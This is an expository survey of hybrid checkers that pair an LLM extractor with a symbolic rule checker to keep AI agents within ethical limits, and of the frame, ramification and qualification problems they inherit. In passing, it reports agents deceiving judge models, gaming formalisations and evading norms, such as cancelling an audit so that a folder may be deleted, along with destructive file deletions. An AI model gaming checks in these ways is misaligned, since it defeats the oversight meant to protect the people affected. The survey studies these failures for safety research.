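# Frame and qualification problems as limits on symbolic ethical checks of LLM agents

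## What a hybrid ethical check is, and the three problems it inherits

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running commands, and editing or deleting files. Most current agents use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, to choose the actions. A hybrid ethical check is one proposal for keeping such an agent within moral limits. A language model writes a formal description of the agent's situation, and a symbolic program uses explicit rules and logic to judge each action.

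The older part of a hybrid ethical check is its formal description of actions and their consequences. Researchers in logic-based AI have studied how to write such descriptions since 1969, and in doing so they encountered the frame, ramification and qualification problems. A hybrid check inherits all three because it needs the same kind of description.

### From proposal to verdict

The check has four steps.

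1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder, and holds it back.
2. A language model, the extractor, turns the available evidence (the user's request, directory listings, messages) into formal facts. It also writes down what the action requires and what it changes, unless human engineers have done so in advance.
3. A symbolic program, the checker, computes what the action would do according to that description and compares the outcome with the rules.
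4. The checker returns a verdict. The system then runs the action or blocks it, and after a refusal the agent can propose something else.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) use a guard to check each action in this way before the agent takes it. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar pipeline to the record of a finished task. If an action is irreversible, such as a deletion, only a check beforehand can prevent the harm.

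The obvious alternative to a hybrid check is to ask a second language model whether the action looks acceptable. Zhou and colleagues think a single judgement is too unreliable for this, because the judge model can overlook one constraint while processing others, get sums wrong, or accept a deceptive agent's explanations. In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a condition that, if the traveller flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750 but books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. A judge model might well approve this because the total is within budget, but once the two dates are recorded as facts, a solver is certain to detect the mismatch.

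Explicit reasons also matter to the people affected by an agent's decisions. Jahn and colleagues object to agents in which one neural network both pursues the goal and makes the moral judgments, because outsiders cannot see the reasons for a decision or find a way to contest it. When a checker refuses an action, it can report the rule and the facts behind the refusal, so someone who thinks the rule is wrong knows which one to challenge.

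Repeatable verdicts are a more modest benefit than they sound. The same facts and rules always yield the same verdict, but *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a checker of this sort for agents' tools, warns that determinism "is not the same as correctness". Only the step after extraction is repeatable, because the extractor can produce different facts from the same input. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that hosted language models can answer an identical request differently even at the setting that minimises randomness.

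The most ambitious reason to use a hybrid check is that it might allow proof. Testers sample an agent's behaviour and may miss the failure that matters, while a proof covers every case within the formal model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. A hybrid check avoids that difficulty by examining only what the agent proposes to do, so nobody has to understand the neural network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defend the general strategy of combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and they note that it can work even if the AI inside remains uninterpretable.

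### An old folder

*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) surveys the standard vocabulary for such models. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as "the folder exists". A state is the truth values of all the fluents at one moment. For example, ten light bulbs, each on or off, make ten fluents and 1,024 possible states. An action model gives an action's preconditions, which must hold for it to work, and its effects, the changes it makes. The fluents, the current state and the action models make up the world model.

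Now suppose that a manager asks an office agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a folder called old_reports, which nobody seems to have opened for years, and proposes to delete it. The office has one rule: destroy nothing that someone still needs. With the extractor's facts filled in and the rule in formal dress, the model might look like this:

```
FLUENTS
  exists(x)     folder x is on the disk
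  needed(x)     someone still needs folder x
  disk_full     the disk is short of space

CURRENT STATE
  exists(old_reports) = true     needed(old_reports) = false
  exists(payroll)     = true     needed(payroll)     = true
  disk_full           = true

ACTION delete(x)
  precondition:  exists(x)
  effects:       exists(x) becomes false
                 disk_full becomes false

RULE
  Forbid an action if, for some x,
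  exists(x) and needed(x) are true before it
  and exists(x) is false after it.
```

To judge delete(old_reports), the checker first confirms the precondition that the folder exists. It then computes the next state by applying the two effects and copying every other value across. Finally, it searches for a needed folder that no longer exists. It finds none, because old_reports is marked "not needed" and payroll still exists, so it returns "permitted". For delete(payroll), the search finds payroll, and the checker can return "forbidden" together with the fact responsible, needed(payroll).

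The example descends directly from one in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), in which a software robot is ordered to bring disk use below 90 percent and obeys by deleting irreplaceable files. Weld and Etzioni's remedy was a constraint that every file must either be on a backup tape or still exist. Before adding an action to its plan, the robot's planner checks each of the action's effects against the constraint. If deleting paper.tex would violate it, the planner must either archive the file first or give up the deletion. Like the folder rule, the constraint concerns changes, so an agent is responsible only for violations it adds and need not repair those it finds.

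Weld and Etzioni explicitly assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action description lists every change the action makes. They also had an easier fluent to evaluate, since a program can look up whether a file is on tape. Whether someone still needs a folder depends on people, their plans and sometimes their legal duties, and a directory listing doesn't contain that information. The language model supplies such facts, and the checker cannot tell on its own whether they are correct.

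### What the proof covers

Write M for the world model, R for the rules and *a* for the proposed action. The checker establishes this much:

> In M, action *a* breaks no rule in R.

The office wants to know something about its actual disk and its actual staff. The guarantee that reaches that far is a conditional:

> If M is faithful and R is right, then no approved action breaks the rules.

M is faithful if it agrees with the real situation in everything that bears on the rules. R is right if it captures what the office means to protect. Both conditions lie outside the proof. (The checker's own code must also be free of bugs, but that is a familiar engineering problem and a comparatively small one.)

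Suppose an accountant opens old_reports once a year for an audit, and none of the extractor's evidence mentions this. Then needed(old_reports) is true in the office but false in M, so the accountant loses the folder even though every step of the proof is correct.

The harm from a faulty rule is just as hard to notice. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) contains a theorem that a system will preserve its declared invariants, conditions that must always hold, even when agents make hostile proposals. The theorem does not guarantee that an invariant expresses the real-world policy behind it, and the system enforces a faulty invariant too. In the office example, a rule about folders does not protect a single needed file on someone's desktop.

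Good proofs can rest on bad translations outside ethics too. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied language models that translate English logic problems into a formal language and then prove the answers. They call a proof valid if the proof-checking software accepts it, and a formalisation faithful if it preserves the meaning of the English. They treat the two properties as independent. One problem referred to "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 formalised this as a design that Max adores, and then reported a false conclusion as true. A second language model, used to detect unfaithful translations, missed the error.

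World models show a similar gap. Djaffal and colleagues had five language models write formal models of nine simple games, 135 attempts in all, and compared them with reference versions. All but one passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 of those 134 matched the reference exactly. This count somewhat overstates the problem, since two sound models can divide the same situation into states differently, but it shows that a model's running without errors is weak evidence of faithfulness. In open-ended situations there may be no single reference to compare with. In another of their scenarios, a hospitality robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company wants mixed tables, and a member of staff tells the robot privately that the venue prefers to separate men and women. M must specify who counts as a party to that decision before a checker can start.

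Agents sometimes delete files because their model of the environment is wrong. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of a September 2026 TechRadar story, describes a coding agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, which are pointers to other places on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. A checker whose world model contained the same mistake would have approved the deletion and supplied a proof to justify it.

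Like the description of the disk, the description of the action can be wrong. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. Most often, the model had tried to create a temporary home directory by redefining the setting that names the user's home directory, and had then deleted the real one by mistake. A check on the intended action would have found nothing wrong.

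Defenders of the approach know that the guarantee depends on the world model. In their definition, Dalrymple and colleagues write that the model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will behave as specified in the real world. If ε is one percent, this lower bound falls to about 61 percent after fifty steps. Calculating the bound requires a value for ε, which nobody knows for a model that an LLM has just written about an unfamiliar office.

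Their broader reply is that any strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point about `needed(old_reports) = false`, which the accountant can read and dispute. It is a much weaker point about a fluent that the extractor never wrote down, because a reader who inspects the model will not find it. As *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) notes of models written as programs, once a program reproduces the declared dynamics exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception.

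### The three inherited problems

Even an extractor that misread nothing would have trouble making M faithful, because some of the trouble comes from describing actions at all.

The **frame problem** is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with one formula for painting an object and another for moving it. These formulas alone don't imply that a painted object keeps its colour when someone moves it. With M actions and N properties, almost M × N extra statements would be needed to say what each action leaves unchanged. Philosophers also use the name for the wider question of how to tell which facts are relevant.

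The **ramification problem** is how to capture an action's indirect effects. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of flipping a switch, which lights a bulb and brightens the room, so that a person can read there. They observe that it would be unnatural to include being able to read in the description of flipping the switch.

The **qualification problem** is that it is impossible to list every condition an action needs to succeed. For example, flipping a switch lights a bulb only if the bulb works, the wiring is sound and no war has cut the power line to the house, and there is always another condition to add.

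Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues class the frame problem as one of notation, which arises however well the modeller has chosen the fluents. In their view, the qualification problem arises earlier, as soon as modelling starts, because any representation must leave out part of the physical situation.

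## Designs that pair a language model with an ethical checker

Engineers built ethical checkers for machines long before language models could help write them. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It intercepted each proposed use of force and checked it against constraints that people had derived by hand from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot could fire only if no constraint forbade it and at least one required it.

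Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues (2016) addressed the case in which every option breaks some rule. Their agent flies an unmanned aircraft. When it has no acceptable plans left, it uses a ranking of ethical principles to pick the plan with the least serious violations. They used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to prove that the agent follows the ranking. The proof covers only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, so it would still hold if the agent landed on people in a field it wrongly believed was empty.

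Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel (2019) extended such judgments from single actions to whole plans. A utilitarian test only has to compare final outcomes. Under the doctrine of double effect, which tolerates some harms as side effects but never as means, the checker must also work out whether a harm helped to bring about the goal. It can do that only if the model lists each action's effects correctly.

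In all three projects, people wrote the effects, rules and moral labels by hand, which is a lot of work even for one narrow setting. Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that designers often have to handcraft the norms, and that the exceptions (and the exceptions to the exceptions) can be even harder to find. Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent that learns from rewards games its norms, for instance by creating a situation where a norm no longer applies. An office agent could pass the folder rule at each step by cancelling the accountant's audit and then deleting the folder, which nobody would need any more.

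Language models could take over much of the handwork. Current designs disagree about which parts to give them.

### GRACE

Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) as a wrapper for almost any kind of agent, including LLMs. It splits each decision among three modules.

1. The Moral Module interprets the situation and works out which kinds of action are permissible. It reasons with default rules, which hold unless a stronger reason defeats them.
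2. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent. It receives the permissible kinds and picks the concrete action that best serves its task.
3. The Guard checks whether that concrete action really belongs to a permissible kind. If it doesn't, the Guard blocks it and can ask for another.

With *o* for the observation at a given moment, the pipeline looks like this:

```
Φ  = MoralModule(o)          permissible kinds of action
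a' = DecisionModule(Φ, o)    proposed action
a  = Guard(a', Φ, o)         action that runs, or a refusal
```

A Moral Advisor outside the wrapper can be a human overseer, an expert committee or some other authority. After a mistake, the advisor reports the action taken, the kind of action expected instead, and the reason. GRACE then identifies which part caused the mistake. If the Moral Module had not listed the expected kind of action, the module revises its rules. Otherwise, the correction goes to the part that chose the action or failed to stop it.

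This is a sensible way to add a missing rule. It helps less when a fact is missing, such as the accountant's audit, because the rule about needed folders was already correct.

The Guard has the hardest job. An agent acts through what Jahn and colleagues call primitive actions, such as calling another program or dialling a number. Moral rules rarely mention these. They concern "macro action types", descriptions such as "protect this person's privacy" that a whole course of action, including its effects, either satisfies or doesn't. Jahn and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same bodily movement is moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder.

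The Guard has to determine whether primitive action *a*, performed in state *s*, counts as an action of type φ, written *a* ⊨ₛ φ in GRACE. In the office example, the command that deletes old_reports counts as freeing disk space. If someone needs those reports, it also counts as destroying a needed record. For this check, the Guard needs a world model that represents the current state and predicts what the command will change. Jahn and colleagues leave the method of checking to each application, and expect the check to be exact in some settings and "probabilistic at best" in others.

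They also require the Moral Module to reason symbolically from propositions about the situation. In their running example, a therapy assistant, these propositions come from a patient's messages. However, something must first translate the messages from English into propositions, and a language model is the obvious candidate.

There is little evidence so far that GRACE works. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with scenarios and point to two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning (training an agent through rewards) and one for LLMs. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tested a forerunner in a simulated world where a robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river, and the robot must neither push them in nor leave them to drown. In initial experiments, the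 robot learned its duties from case-by-case corrections and acted on them. But this world was easy to describe because the right action depended mostly on whether anyone was on the bridge or in the water. A rule-based program also served as the moral judge.

Dargasz's bridge example also shows a limit of any check that only filters actions. A filter can enforce the duty not to push people into the river, but not the duty to rescue them, because rescue is a task the robot must be trained to perform.

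When the GRACE paper appeared in January 2026, a full open-source implementation was still under development. Jahn and colleagues planned to test how much moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether it can incorporate advice from real human overseers. They had not yet chosen a concrete logic for macro action types or a way to generate the Guard automatically from it. For now, GRACE is a careful description of an architecture, and the part that connects a command to its moral description is mostly unbuilt.

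### Checking the call and ignoring the consequences

One way to avoid the Guard's problem is to write rules about data the software already has. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) does this with AgenticRei, a prototype that checks an LLM agent's tool calls against an organisation's policies. The agent's software validates each call against a fixed format before AgenticRei receives it, so an ordinary program can reduce the call to a triple of actor, action and target. A logic engine outside the LLM compares the triple with the policies and returns "permit", "prohibit" or a default denial. The default denial also covers crashes, timeouts and actions that no rule mentions. In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than ten milliseconds.

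The policies can do more than permit or forbid an action. Permission to install software can come with a duty to notify the head of information security, and one rule can override another for an agent that presents the right credential. The engine also reasons over an ontology, a formal hierarchy of categories. If the ontology lists genetic test results as a kind of protected health information, a ban on reading protected health information also covers genetic test results, with no change to the policy.

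AgenticRei has no extractor in the sense used here, because the LLM supplies only the proposed call. This has the advantage that a malicious instruction that fools the agent cannot alter how the logic engine evaluates the call. But the engine also has no description of what the call will do. It can stop an agent from deleting old_reports if somebody has classified the folder as a protected record. If the folder counts as an ordinary one that agents may delete, the accountant loses it as before. Duties have a similar gap. The system is certain to register the duty to notify someone, but the agent still has to send the notice, and AgenticRei can only track the deadline and raise an alarm.

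Joshi and colleagues admit that writing such policies takes experts in both governance and logic. They suggest that an LLM might draft the policies, which would then be formally verified, but leave this to future work.

### Letting the model draft the rules

In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) have a language model do that drafting and put a person in charge of the result. The user provides a planning problem in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation for action models, and describes the initial state, any assumptions, and one or more broad principles such as beneficence or privacy.

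The language model then proposes ethical rules for this situation and explains each one. The explanations matter because the same principle can support an action in one situation and oppose it in another. Beneficence, for example, may justify an unauthorised shortcut when a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but count against it on a leisure trip. The user adds, deletes or rewrites rules, and rates the importance of their ethical features (dishonesty, for example) from 1 to 5. The model turns the rules into code, which the user reviews. A program converts the code into ordinary PDDL with action costs, and a standard planner produces a plan. The user sees this plan beside the one the planner makes without the ethical rules.

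Here an expert supplies the world model and the language model supplies the rules, the reverse of the folder example, where the office supplied the rule and the extractor supplied the facts.

Assigning a cost to a bad action is weaker than prohibiting it. If the only route to the goal includes that action, the planner can still return a plan that contains it. A fire crew may want this, but it is not what people usually mean by an ethical limit.

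For the underlying method, Zhong and colleagues report a similarity score of 0.82 for the generated rules and a success rate of 82.2 percent for generating code, results they call promising but not exceptional. The tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model from early 2025, so a current model might well do better. Sentence similarity is a lenient way to grade a rule, because "tell the patient" and "do not tell the patient" share most of their words.

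The human review is supposed to catch such errors. Zhong and colleagues assume that users know some PDDL, but concede that the intended users probably won't. A care-home nurse could correct the English rules but would have to trust the code.

FormalJudge, the system behind the Paris booking example, gives the language model still more of the work. Zhou and colleagues have a model write the specification in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and extract the facts. Only the verdict comes from an exact program, the solver Z3. They acknowledge that translating natural-language requirements into formal ones is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it correctly in every case. As a compromise, they break the job into small factual claims that a model can extract one at a time. This suits a claim like "the flight lands on 16 March", but it doesn't make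 it any easier to know whether an equally short claim like "nobody needs this folder" is true.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this idea is the "guaranteed safe AI" programme of Dalrymple and colleagues, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. They want advanced AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Where a full proof isn't possible, they accept a limit on the probability of failure. Jahn and colleagues present GRACE as an extension of this programme into ethics.

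Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the world model is a challenge and discuss several ways to build one. Engineers can write it by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers. This makes the model's assumptions easiest to understand, but it may not be feasible for an AI that deals directly with human users or the world economy. Language models can write it as a set of probabilistic programs, which scales better and produces a model people can read, though its predictions may be inaccurate. A system can also learn the model from data, at the risk of confident errors in new situations. To reduce that risk, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the system keep many candidate theories and weight them by the evidence. The most ambitious approach is to derive the model from the laws of physics. This would take an immense amount of computation, and predicting whether a molecule is toxic would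 still require facts about human cells.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A world model that a language model writes as a program reaches level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. People have little time for an audit if an extractor writes a new model for each proposed action.

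Any such model has to include people, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe human behaviour both readably and accurately. They therefore propose listing a set of things each person might do and requiring a proof that covers all of them. In the office, the list would have to allow for somebody needing old_reports. This would protect the accountant, but the checker would refuse nearly every deletion, so the disk would stay full.

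They answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This seems unconvincing, because such an AI's model might be inside a neural network, which would not help a verifier that needs a model people can read and check.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach has "just moved" the safety problem "around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out the threats directly. Djaffal and colleagues add a more specific worry. Planners can compute safety measures such as reversibility (whether the agent can undo what it has done), but they compute them from the model they are given. If a language model leaves a stakeholder out of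 that model or adds an invented outcome, the measure changes, and even a flawless planner cannot correct for the error.

A detailed defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, grants that the guarantees concern a model but argues that the model needn't be exact, only a "sound overapproximation" that allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, for instance, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This cautious test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. As a further safeguard, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup when they diverge.

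The same defence rejects fully automated world modelling, because the modelling AI's mistakes or hidden aims would then pass into the guarantee. It calls instead for AI to assist human experts whose models people can audit. It also recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but describes it as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. An LLM agent deciding whether a colleague still needs a folder clearly faces a problem of this last kind.

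The programme has changed course since 2024. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a version of it called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by May 2026 ARIA had moved that plan's £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. ARIA also thought timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. Safeguarded AI's first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of what needs modelling is software.

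Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write world models with AI and find the hidden assumptions. Faster proving makes this work more urgent, because a checker can now certify far more models than anyone has time to read.

The table shows who or what supplies each part of these designs. An LLM may also propose the actions under review.

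| Design | Left to a language model | Left to a person | Left to an exact specification or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built systems of Arkin, Dennis and Fisher, and Lindner | Nothing | Action effects, rules and moral rankings | Comparison of actions or plans with the rules |
| AgenticRei, by Joshi and colleagues | Nothing in the check itself | Policies and the hierarchy of categories | Call format, reduction to a triple, verdict |
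| Principles2Plan, by Zhong and colleagues | Draft rules and their code | Action model, initial state, principles, corrections and ratings | Conversion into costs, search for a plan |
| GRACE, by Jahn and colleagues | Potentially, turning observations into propositions | Corrections and reasons, through the Moral Advisor | Moral reasoning and the core of the Guard |
| FormalJudge, by Zhou and colleagues | Formal specification and extracted facts | The original request | The solver's verdict |
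| Guaranteed safe AI, by Dalrymple and colleagues | Potentially, drafts of the world model and specification | Acceptable levels of risk, audit of the model | Proof, or a limit on the probability of failure |

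## The frame problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged

To judge delete(old_reports), the checker applied the action's two effects and copied every other value into the next state. Ordinary logic does not justify that copying, because the two effects alone do not imply even that payroll still exists.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969, when they wrote axioms for looking up a telephone number and dialling it. As Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, they could not prove that the plan would work, even for a caller who had a telephone and a phone book and whose friend was at home. The axioms did not rule out that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear or change where the friend was, so McCarthy and Hayes had to add statements that it does neither.

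Researchers call such statements frame axioms. The office would need this one, among many others:

```
If exists(payroll) is true before delete(old_reports),
then exists(payroll) is true after it.
```

Suppose the office agent has 20 actions and 50 fluents, and each action changes 3 fluents:

```
pairs of an action and a fluent     20 × 50 = 1,000
pairs where the fluent changes      20 ×  3 =    60
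frame axioms for the other pairs    20 × 47 =   940
```

Each new fluent can add another 20 frame axioms. A language model could write 940 of them in minutes, so writing them is less of a burden than it was in 1969, but somebody still has to check them, and some are doubtful. For example, Schubert points out that in a world with other people, a friend may well go out while the caller is looking up the number, which casts doubt on an axiom saying that the lookup leaves the friend at home.

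It would be much better to assume, as a single general rule, that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Logicians call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it, because the law has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and adding a formula to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, moving an object doesn't change its colour unless somebody moves it into a pot of paint.

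### STRIPS: copy everything that is not on the list

Engineers soon found a way around the problem. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planning program for a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. An earlier planner by Cordell Green had needed an axiom stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after every move it might have to prove again that a particular box was still in place. Nilsson and Fikes dropped these axioms and instead gave each action an add list of facts it makes true and a delete list of facts the program can no longer rely on. The program carries every other fact into the next state.

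For delete(old_reports), the delete list contains exists(old_reports) and disk_full, and the add list is empty. Across all 20 actions, the lists have 60 entries instead of 940 frame axioms. PDDL uses the same convention, as did the checker in the folder example.

Some facts depend on others. For example, whether box 1 is next to box 2 depends on where both boxes are, so the fact that they are adjacent may stop being true when the robot moves either one. Nilsson and Fikes had the program store each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on, so that it could discard the derived fact when one of those was removed. This works only for dependencies that somebody has recorded.

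The copying takes place outside the logic. A theorem prover handles queries about one state at a time, and a separate routine computes the next state. Many logicians found this unsatisfying because they wanted to state inertia as an axiom, so that it would appear in proofs like any other premise, and to describe richer worlds. Vo and Foo (2011) note in *Reasoning about Action* that STRIPS often cannot express domains with simultaneous actions or constraints that link several fluents.

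### Minimising abnormality, and the gun that unloads itself

McCarthy's own proposal, from the 1980s, was to treat change as abnormal and assume as little of it as possible. It needs one general axiom:

```
If fluent f is true in state s,
and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s,
then f is true after a.
```

Each known change is then recorded as an abnormality. For example, going to sleep is abnormal with respect to being awake. The next step is to consider every complete history that satisfies the axioms, where a history gives each fluent a truth value at each step. A history is discarded if another history has only some of its abnormalities and no others. A conclusion is accepted if it is true in all the remaining histories. This technique, called circumscription, looked like a solution because any unlisted change would be an unnecessary abnormality, so histories containing it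 should be discarded.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested default reasoning on a small example now known as the Yale shooting problem. A man, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. The example includes only three facts about change: loading makes the gun loaded, shooting with a loaded gun makes Fred dead, and such a shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive. Waiting has no listed effects.

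Everyone expects Fred to die. Yet two histories survive the minimisation:

| | Expected history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After load | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After wait | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After shoot | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Only abnormality | The shot ends Fred's life | The wait unloads the gun |

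If waiting is normal, the gun stays loaded and the shot is abnormal. The shot is normal only if the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, which is also abnormal. Each history therefore has exactly one abnormality, and because the two abnormalities differ, neither history's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's. Circumscription keeps both histories, so it cannot determine whether Fred is alive or dead after the shot.

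Hanks and McDermott attributed the problem to the order of reasoning. Someone who reasons forward from the start assumes that the wait changes nothing, so the gun is still loaded and Fred dies. Reasoning backward from the end, one assumes instead that the shot leaves Fred alive, and infers that the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. People reason forward, so that changes happen as late as possible, but circumscription compares sets of abnormalities without regard to time. Hanks and McDermott got the same result from two other logics of default reasoning.

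An ethical checker built on this logic would have trouble with the shot even with a complete list of effects. If it approved every action it could not prove harmful, it would approve the shot. A rule of approving only actions it could prove harmless would lead it to refuse correctly, but only because it could not prove the shot harmless, not because it had found the harm. If it used the first history its solver produced, the verdict would depend on which history came first.

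Several repairs followed. Yoav Shoham's logic selects the histories in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. Vo and Foo describe a 1989 fix by Andrew Baker that lets the state an action leads to vary during the minimisation, whereas McCarthy had varied which facts hold in a given state. Baker's version handles the shooting correctly, but it needs extra axioms, including some about which states exist, and Vo and Foo conclude that each domain needs its own carefully designed minimisation. Hanks and McDermott had already objected to this kind of repair, arguing that an axiom explains very little if people must adjust it until it yields conclusions they had reached by other means. They also conceded that postponing change is sometimes wrong. If several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to doubt that the gun was still loaded.

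### One axiom per fluent

Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert asked which actions could have changed a given fluent, rather than what each action leaves unchanged. Schubert imagines a room with a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room, and the robot picks up a box with the cat in it and carries it somewhere else. The doormat could have changed colour only if the man or the robot had painted or dyed it. Neither did, so it has the same colour as before. This conclusion requires no axiom relating walking or carrying to colour.

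Schubert calls a statement of the form "this changes only if one of these actions occurs" an explanation closure axiom. Such axioms are compact because only a few actions change any given fluent, while each action leaves a great many fluents unchanged.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to produce these axioms mechanically from the ordinary list of effects. Vo and Foo describe his method as combining Schubert's approach with an earlier one by Edwin Pednault. In the notation below, F(s) means that fluent F is true in state s, and do(a,s) is the state that results from doing action *a* in s. The symbols →, ≡, ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "implies", "if and only if", "and", "or" and "not".

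First, collect every way of making F true into one condition, γ⁺(a,s), and every way of making it false into another, γ⁻(a,s). For exists(payroll), γ⁺ might be "*a* creates payroll or restores it from a backup", and γ⁻ would be "*a* deletes payroll". The effects then take this form:

```
γ⁺(a,s) →  F(do(a,s))
γ⁻(a,s) → ¬F(do(a,s))
```

Next, assume that the two conditions leave nothing out. If F became true, something in γ⁺ must have occurred, and if F became false, something in γ⁻ must have:

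```
¬F(s) ∧  F(do(a,s)) → γ⁺(a,s)
 F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a,s)) → γ⁻(a,s)
```

Finally, merge all four lines into one. After action *a*, F is true if *a* made it true, or if it was true already and *a* did not make it false:

```
F(do(a,s)) ≡ γ⁺(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s))
```

This is Reiter's successor-state axiom. The merger is sound as long as the action is possible and γ⁺ and γ⁻ never hold together. For the left-to-right direction, suppose F is true after *a*. If F was false before, γ⁺ holds by the completeness assumption. If F was true before, γ⁻ cannot hold, because *a* would then have made F false. For the right-to-left direction, γ⁺ makes F true directly, and if F was already true and γ⁻ does not hold, F stays true by completeness.

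The office agent needs one such axiom for each of its 50 fluents, and these axioms contain the 60 known changes. It also needs the preconditions of its 20 actions and a general statement that actions with different names are different. To determine whether payroll still exists after delete(old_reports), the checker examines γ⁻ for exists(payroll). The only entry is delete(payroll), which is a different action, so payroll still exists.

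Fred's case also comes out as it should. The only listed way for him to stop being alive is a shot from a loaded gun, and nothing on the gun's list of ways to become unloaded matches waiting:

```
loaded(do(a,s)) ≡ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
alive(do(a,s))  ≡ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))
```

After load and wait, the gun is loaded. After shoot, Fred is dead, and no other history satisfies the axioms.

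### A solved problem, on one condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the technical frame problem is more or less solved, citing Murray Shanahan's 1997 book and Vladimir Lifschitz's later survey. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and researchers have found adequate ways to do so.

In the early 1990s, Erik Sandewall assembled about a dozen standard test problems and found that most of the popular logics failed on them. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, applied closure axioms and ordinary deduction to the same problems and obtained the expected conclusions in nearly every case. The exception was a variant of a puzzle about a potato in a car's tailpipe, which is a problem about preconditions.

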